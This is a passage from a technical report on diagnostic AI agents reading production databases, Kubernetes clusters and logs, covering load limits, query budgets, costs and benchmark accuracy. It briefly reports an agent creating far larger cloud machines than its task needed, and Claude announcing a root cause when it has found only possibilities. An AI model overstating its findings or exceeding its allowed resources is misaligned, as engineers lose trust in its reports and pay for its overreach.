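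The shop may also promote the replica to replace the main database if that database fails. Existing sessions stay connected and can then start write transactions. The agent's scan would then be running on the database that serves checkout, and only the role's lack of write permission would stop the agent from changing data. The shop should give its agents a replica that it never promotes, and use the `triage_agent` role there too.

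### Large list requests in Kubernetes

The API server in a Kubernetes cluster can run out of memory if callers request too many objects at once. Before version 1.33, it assembled the whole response to a `list` request in memory before sending any of it. In a benchmark published with that version (Kubernetes, 2025), ten simultaneous requests for 1 GB each used 70–80 GB of memory. Sending the objects one at a time reduced this to 3 GB.

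An engineer whose employer runs clusters of more than 5,000 machines describes, on the blog ahmet.im, API servers going from 20 GB of memory to 200 GB within seconds. If one of them crashes, its work moves to the others, which may crash in turn. The post also describes a problem similar to the one with LIMIT. A caller can ask for 500 objects at a time, but versions up to 1.33 ignored that limit and returned everything if the request also accepted possibly outdated data from the server's cache.

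Upgrading Kubernetes helps a great deal. Between versions 1.31 and 1.34, the developers moved most `list` requests from etcd, the database behind the API server, to a cache in the server's memory (Kubernetes, 2025). thenote.app's *Kubernetes v1.37* reports a further change, now in beta, that sends large reads from etcd in pieces.

The shop's agent is very unlikely to cause such a crash, because the cluster is small and the agent's role covers one namespace. An agent with a cluster-wide role at a large company could cause one by listing every pod several times in parallel.

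Kubernetes limits such callers through its API Priority and Fairness feature. According to Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness*, the API server divides its capacity into seats and gives each priority level a share. A request normally takes one seat, but a `list` that the server expects to return many objects takes more. Within a level, the server can queue each caller's requests separately so that one caller can't crowd out the others. By default, an agent's service account goes into a level for ordinary programs, separate from the one for the cluster's own controllers.

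An administrator can create a separate priority level for agents. In an example from the SoCal Linux Expo slides *Kubernetes API Priority and Fairness* (2026), a level with 5 of 245 shares on a server with 600 seats gets 600 × 5 ÷ 245, or about 12 seats. Adding a 5-share level for agents would raise the total to 250 shares and give that level 12 seats. A level can borrow unused seats from others, so the administrator also has to restrict borrowing to make 12 a firm limit. Palark used a level with 5 shares and short queues to control requests from a networking program. Restarting that program had caused large jumps in memory use, which stopped after the change.

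The feature relies on the server's estimate of how much a `list` will return. That estimate can be badly wrong, and ahmet.im gives the example of a request that looks as if it will return 100 objects but returns 100,000. The feature doesn't cover log streaming, and it exempts the administrators' group `system:masters`. An agent that uses a cluster administrator's credentials behind a read-only flag may therefore have no load limit.

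### Log searches that cost money

Some telemetry services charge per search or by the amount of data scanned. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, charges for bytes scanned by default, so adding LIMIT to a query usually doesn't reduce the bill. Chawla warns that an agent's bursts of up to 27 queries would exceed the budget of a team using such a service. The article promotes ClickHouse as the alternative, but a simple calculation supports the concern.

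In a forum thread called *Warning*, a user of HTTP Archive, a public collection of data about websites, reported a $14,000 BigQuery charge. Someone who replied estimated that the user's queries had processed about 2.5 petabytes, or $5.60 per terabyte. At that rate, if each of an agent's 27 queries scanned 2 terabytes of logs (an illustrative figure), one investigation would cost about $300. If the service stores logs by date and time, restricting each search to the hour around the fault would greatly reduce the cost.

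Google offers a firmer limit for its own data agents. According to Google Cloud's *Manage BigQuery costs for Conversational Analytics API agents*, the agent makes a trial run before each query to estimate how much data the query will scan. If the estimate exceeds a cap the team has set, the query fails without a charge. Google doesn't support a daily quota for a single agent, so it recommends giving an expensive agent its own project and setting the quota there. These controls work only for teams that pay by the volume of data scanned, not those that reserve capacity.

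A service may also limit how many searches an account can run at once. The shop's three agents and its engineer would then share an allowance, and the engineer's search at 2:15 could fail because the agents had used all of it. Separate credentials wouldn't help because the limit applies to the whole account, so the shop would need to cap the agents' searches itself.

### Outages and bills so far

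As of early October 2026, there appear to be no well-documented public cases of a diagnostic agent's reads causing an outage or a large bill. The closest comparable outage came from ordinary monitoring software. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how a new telemetry service disrupted all the company's products for more than four hours on 11 December 2024. The service made every machine in each cluster send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API servers, which soon overwhelmed them. Tests on a smaller cluster had shown no problem. Engineers found the cause within minutes but couldn't remove the service because they couldn't get through to the overloaded API servers.

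InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes two large AWS bills. In one case, an agent created far larger machines than its task needed and ran up $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. In the other, thieves used stolen keys to run $14,000 worth of AI model calls in a day. Neither bill came from reading data, but both cases are relevant to log searches because AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. A budget alert based on that data may arrive long after the investigation has ended.

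The lack of public cases doesn't show that reads are harmless. An agent usually works on a system that is already failing, so a team may not notice that the agent made it slower, and few companies publish such details. Still, 27 queries are very few for a database that handles thousands a second. Most investigations probably cause no noticeable load, and the danger comes from the occasional query that scans a huge table.

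### Which limits hold

In PostgreSQL, an administrator can attach load limits to the agent's role. They differ in whether the agent can lift them.

| Limit on `triage_agent` | What it restricts | Can the agent lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| `CONNECTION LIMIT 2` | Sessions open at the same time | No |
| `temp_file_limit = '1GB'` | Disk space for each process's temporary files | No |
| `statement_timeout = '10s'` | Running time of one statement | Yes, for its own session |
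| `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '10s'` | Time a transaction stays open while the model decides what to do next | Yes, for its own session |

After the outage, AWS recommended `temp_file_limit` to MIT, which would also stop an agent from filling the disk the same way. The connection limit keeps agents from using up connections that checkout or the engineer needs, but two sessions can still run two full scans.

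The statement timeout has the largest effect on the shop's nine scans. Each agent's three attempts would end within 30 seconds in total, and at 300 MB per second the agents would read at most 9 GB instead of 1,080 GB. Because the agent can lift this limit, the shop's monitoring software should also end the agent's sessions from outside:

```sql
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
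WHERE usename = 'triage_agent'
  AND now() - xact_start > interval '1 minute';
```

The monitoring software needs its own role with permission to end sessions. MIT's engineers used a similar query to end everything that had run for more than ten minutes.

A timeout limits how long each statement runs but not how many times an agent retries it. An agent that repeats a query as soon as it fails can keep the disk busy indefinitely. Cockroach Labs, a database company, recommends waiting longer after each failure and varying the wait at random, so that many agents don't retry at the same time. It says most agent frameworks don't do this by default, so the shop may have to build it into the MCP server.

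Before running a query, the server can also check it with PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command, which returns the plan and an estimated cost without running the query. The server has to block EXPLAIN ANALYZE, which does run it. Reading the whole of `stock_changes` would have an estimated cost of more than 14 million, while looking up one row through an index typically costs less than ten, so even a rough threshold separates the two. The estimate is less reliable for a search with LIMIT, because PostgreSQL calculates it as if matching rows were spread evenly through the table and ten of them would turn up early. If there are no matching rows, PostgreSQL reads the whole table despite the low estimate, so the server needs the timeout as well.

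Rejecting a resource-intensive query is more useful if the agent learns why. Liu and colleagues propose that databases tell agents how much work a query would take and suggest a narrower one, such as a query covering a single state instead of the whole country. In the shop, the server could tell the agent to restrict the search to one product or to use an indexed column.

A budget for the whole investigation limits the many small queries that pass every other check. The MCP server can keep the count, so the model doesn't control it. The shop might allow 30 queries, slightly more than the highest number in ClickHouse's test, and 60 seconds of total database time. The budget should apply to the incident, not to each agent session, because otherwise three alarms for the same fault would triple it. The server can also store answers and share them between sessions. This works well for table descriptions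 and deployment history, but a stored list of database sessions would be out of date within seconds. When the budget runs out, the agent should report what it has found and what it hasn't checked, and the engineer can decide whether the database can handle more queries.

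## How much diagnosis is lost when access is narrowed

Each restriction on the agent's access also removes evidence it might need. How much that matters depends on the fault, even when the symptoms are identical. In the shop's lock fault, the stock import keeps rows locked and checkouts wait for them. Suppose that on another night the import runs normally, but a new version of checkout goes live at 1:50 with the wrong address for the service that quotes delivery charges. Every checkout that needs a quote waits eight seconds for a reply, gives up and applies a standard charge. On both nights, the alarm reports only that many checkouts take nine seconds.

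### Two faults at four levels of access

In the table, "confirmed" means the agent has direct evidence of the cause. The final test is still whether checkout recovers after the engineer's repair.

| What the agent can read | Lock held by the stock import | Wrong address in the new checkout version | What a person must fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Suspected, unless PostgreSQL logs lock waits | Suspected | The list of blocking sessions or the release history |
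| Logs, cluster state and metrics | Strongly suspected | Confirmed | The list of blocking sessions |
| The same, with a masked read replica | Strongly suspected | Confirmed | The list of blocking sessions |
| The same, with direct read access to the production database | Confirmed | Confirmed | Nothing for the diagnosis |

With logs alone, the agent can only suspect the import unless someone has turned on PostgreSQL's `log_lock_waits` setting. PostgreSQL then logs any lock wait that exceeds a threshold, one second by default, with the process numbers of the waiting session and the lock's holder. The agent can match the holder to the import if other log lines include process numbers. The lock-wait entry normally also contains the waiting statement, so Maria's email address could end up in the log.

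On the night of the bad release, checkout's log records requests to the delivery service that got no reply. The delivery service's log contains ordinary requests from other programs but none from checkout. The agent can suspect a wrong address or a network fault, but someone has to look up what changed.

Cluster state and metrics are enough to diagnose the release fault. If the address is in the pod definition, the agent can find the change by comparing the old and new replica sets. Kubernetes replaces pods gradually by default, so some old pods may still be running, and metrics would show them responding faster than the new ones. For the lock, the agent can see that the import changed version and is still running, and that the database's processors are mostly idle, which makes overload unlikely, but it can't tell which session holds the lock.

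The masked replica adds nothing to either diagnosis. It doesn't show the queue of checkouts, and queries on its copy of the stock table return at once, so an agent could wrongly conclude that the database is healthy. A replica is more useful for diagnosing faults in the data and for measuring damage. After the bad release, the agent could count the orders that received the standard delivery charge, if the masked view includes that column.

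With direct access, the agent can confirm the lock only because it can see the production database's list of sessions. The shop could therefore give the agent logs, cluster state, metrics and the fixed query `show_blocking_sessions`, and the agent could diagnose both faults without reading any table. Monitoring software could also run that query whenever an alarm fires and write the result to the log, where even an agent with access only to logs would find it.

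### What the benchmarks let an agent read

Researchers usually measure diagnosis by causing faults on purpose and checking whether an agent names the right cause. Many use OpenRCA, which *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes as 335 cases from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. The agent gets recorded logs, metrics and traces but can't query a cluster or a database. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) notes that every system is given the correct half-hour, which still contains about 2 GB of telemetry. A question may ask for the faulty component, the type of fault and the start time to within a minute, and an answer earns full credit only if every requested detail is right.

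Scores on OpenRCA vary widely with how the telemetry reaches the model. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same condensed summary of each incident, and the models solved only 10.5% and 10.6% of the incidents. *EviRCA* (2026), which extracts evidence before the model starts reasoning, reports 62.7% on the telecom cases, compared with 11.8% for the agent published with OpenRCA, using the same models. The telecom set has only 51 cases, so each is worth about two percentage points.

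Other benchmarks let the agent inspect a Kubernetes cluster. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays saved snapshots of 754 faults, so the agent can read but has nothing live to change. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a live cluster and accepts any `kubectl` command. It describes two earlier live benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, as oversimplified because they mostly inject one fault into an otherwise quiet system. *SREGym*'s 90 problems include hardware and operating-system faults, along with harmless disturbances the agent must ignore. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) runs 20 tasks on realistic business applications and grades whether the agent's repair works and lasts.

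| Benchmark | What the agent can read | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, telecom cases | Recorded logs, metrics and traces | 62.7% fully correct, from *EviRCA* |
| OpenRCA, bank cases | A summary of logs, metrics and traces, compared with normal operation | 48.7% fully correct, from Lee and colleagues |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Saved cluster state | 76% of causes correct, according to Fu and colleagues |
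| SREGym | Live logs, metrics, traces and cluster state | 38.1% to 72.6% of diagnoses accepted, from Clark and colleagues |
| Incident-Arena | Live logs and metrics, with limited access to the application | 64.3% of repairs successful, from Fu and colleagues |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tasks, models and marking schemes differ. Clark and colleagues tested agents running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both of which now have successors.

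Wide access alone doesn't ensure a correct diagnosis. The SREGym agents could run nearly any query they liked, and the best of them got more than a quarter of the diagnoses wrong. Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, which tests repairs on live PostgreSQL databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Part of that gap may come from difficulty with repairs rather than diagnosis.

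A correct diagnosis can also lack support. Fu and colleagues report that on Cloud-OpsBench, 76% of the causes were right, but the chain of evidence was complete only 38% of the time. An engineer who receives an unsupported diagnosis has to collect the missing evidence before acting on it, which uses up much of the time the agent saved.

### Removing logs, metrics or traces

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of narrower access in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They converted telemetry from two test applications into alerts and gave the alerts to six open-weight models. They then repeated the diagnoses, withholding one type of telemetry at a time.

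| Withheld | Effect on the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Metrics | Accuracy in locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points |
| Logs | Accuracy in naming the type of fault fell by up to 13 points |
| Traces | Accuracy in naming both often rose, by up to 7 points |

The result for traces doesn't mean that the shop should switch them off. Riddell and colleagues also gave the models a hand-built map of which services depend on each other and which machines they run on, and the models still had that map when traces were removed. The trace alerts were also noisy and numerous, and they drew the models' attention away from rarer but more useful signals.

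All six models did poorly at the task. Even with three guesses, the best named the correct location and type for only 36% of the faults in the easier application and 9% in the harder one. A stronger model might therefore lose a different amount of accuracy when the same data is missing.

Metrics also did best in an earlier comparison. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) scored 42.78 points with metrics alone, 31.09 with traces alone and 23.59 with logs alone, and reports that logs and metrics were the best combination. Each data type has its own analysis module, and the paper attributes much of the lead to the two-stage analysis used for metrics, so a better log module might narrow the gap.

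Both comparisons suggest that limiting an agent to logs makes it considerably worse at diagnosis. But OpenRCA's faults include overloaded processors and lost network packets, which show up directly in metrics. Forty checkouts waiting for a lock use almost no processor time, so one log line naming the lock's holder is more useful there than a full set of machine metrics. Neither experiment measured how much a database's list of sessions helps an agent.

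### Getting more from the same data

An agent can get much better at diagnosis without any additional access. Lee and colleagues found the reason in the summaries of OpenRCA's bank cases, which didn't show the model what was normal. The faulty component was among the candidates in 99% of incidents but had the most extreme score in only 8%. One memory metric rose and fell every five minutes as a program cleared out unused data, and the standard summary flagged it as abnormal in 97% of the periods without a fault.

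Lee and colleagues added each signal's false-warning rate and trained a small model to choose better between candidates. The small model solved 48.7% of the bank cases, against 18.5% for a larger model designed for the same job. Its training used incidents from the same bank, so the false-warning rates alone don't account for the gain.

To separate the effect of the data from that of knowing how to read it, Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 the same extracted evidence every time and varied only the written rules for telling the system's faults apart. It solved 11 of 78 cases without rules, 15 with rules written only from the names of the faults and metrics, and 28 with rules drawn from solved cases on a sister system. Most of the improvement therefore came from experience with actual incidents. They also report that another diagnostic system, RCAFlow, fell from 40.44% to 12.50% on the bank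 cases without its knowledge base.

The order in which a model receives evidence also affects how well it diagnoses faults. In *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 found the faulty component in 23.75% of cases when it received all the logs, metrics and traces directly. Combining them in stages, from traces to metrics to logs, raised this to 48.25%.

These results support the CNCF post's advice to give an existing coding agent context before evaluating a specialised product. For the shop, that context could be a description of how an order passes through its programs, its normal checkout times and the causes of past incidents. None of this requires customer records. A fixed procedure may help less than a team expects. When Gopal and Krishnan removed a prescribed five-step method from the prompt, the number of cases solved without rules rose from 11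 to 22. The difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests, so it justifies testing a fixed procedure but not discarding it.

### What engineers find in real incidents

Palcuie says flatly that Claude can't fix Anthropic's incidents, but now opens Claude before the monitoring dashboards. Palcuie had given Claude a file describing how a request moves through the service, and Claude also has a company-wide guide to the most important data tables.

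The worst failures in Palcuie's account were not caused by missing access. Claude's servers cache intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole prompt for each new word. When they lose that cache, they have to redo the work, and requests and errors rise together. Claude repeatedly blamed the number of requests and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times, and says that adding the correction to its standing instructions fixes this case but not the next mistake of the same kind. Written rules may therefore work better in a benchmark, where the types of fault recur, than in a service that keeps failing in new ways.

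Faults caused by a change, such as the shop's bad release, are easier to diagnose. Anthropic keeps a record of major changes across the company, and Palcuie gives Claude the time of the incident and asks what changed. Claude quickly finds candidates, but it may announce the root cause when it has only found three possibilities. Another engineer at Anthropic asked Claude why about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch for part of a program) that someone had turned on that morning.

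Palcuie also has Claude use a trace ID to follow a single failed request through several systems and build a timeline. An agent that can look up one trace when it needs it has much less to sort through than the models in Riddell and colleagues' experiment, which were given traces in bulk. This may be why traces made those models perform worse.

Chawla reports that GPT-5 could not reliably find root causes in ClickHouse's test, even with detailed telemetry, and attributes this to missing context. Teams often keep full logs for only 7 to 14 days and drop fields such as user and request IDs to save money. This is a vendor's account of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but the argument about dropped fields is still sound. If the shop's logs contain no order numbers, an agent can't connect a failed payment to the checkout that caused it, however much access it has.

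### Faults that depend on customer data

One of Palcuie's incidents is a good argument for letting an agent read individual records. On New Year's Eve, Anthropic's service began returning errors, and Claude traced them to a bug in image processing. It then opened three failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and they belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period with the same email template. Claude concluded that the errors came from fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug and not alerted the fraud team.

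A masked view could have supported most of these steps. The agent needed the number of images, an account number and the time of each signup, but not anyone's name. Matching the email template would have required a mask that hides each address but keeps its pattern. But before that night, nobody had a reason to include the number of images in a view. An engineer could have added the column once the agent asked for it, with some delay.

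Privacy restrictions have also slowed human engineers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. According to a passage Willison quotes from it, internal privacy controls limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback. The company's quality tests had also missed the problem, so the restriction wasn't the only reason for the delay, and the passage doesn't estimate how much of the delay it caused.

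### What nobody has compared

An agent with narrow access can still be useful for faults like the bad release. Agents have also found many causes in recorded telemetry and saved cluster state. A logs-only agent is more likely to be useless when the fault is a database lock, although a single logging setting can change that.

The shop's two faults and every benchmark above fit the opposite claim, that most of the value is available without raw customer rows. But a benchmark whose faults are overloaded processors and wrong network ports can't test that claim properly, because customers' records would rarely help diagnose such faults. The sanitised-telemetry experiment, in which placeholders barely changed the agent's success rate, has the same weakness. Nobody appears to have measured how often real incidents resemble the New Year's Eve fraud.

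There also appears to be no published experiment that runs one agent on the same faults at all four levels of access. Incident-Arena comes closest, with Fu and colleagues defining three levels that range from a few specific diagnostic and repair tools to source code access. However, each task has a fixed set of tools, so a difference in scores between levels could come from the tasks rather than the level of access.

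The shop can collect better evidence about its own service. Whenever the agent reports that something is missing, the engineer can record what they fetched and whether it changed the diagnosis. If the missing item is nearly always the list of blocking sessions, the shop should add that query. If the agent keeps asking for order details, a wider masked view may be justified. The shop can also rerun past incidents with and without each source of data, if it saved the telemetry at the time. It has to save the list of blocking sessions as soon as an alarm fires, because nobody can reconstruct it after the lock is gone.
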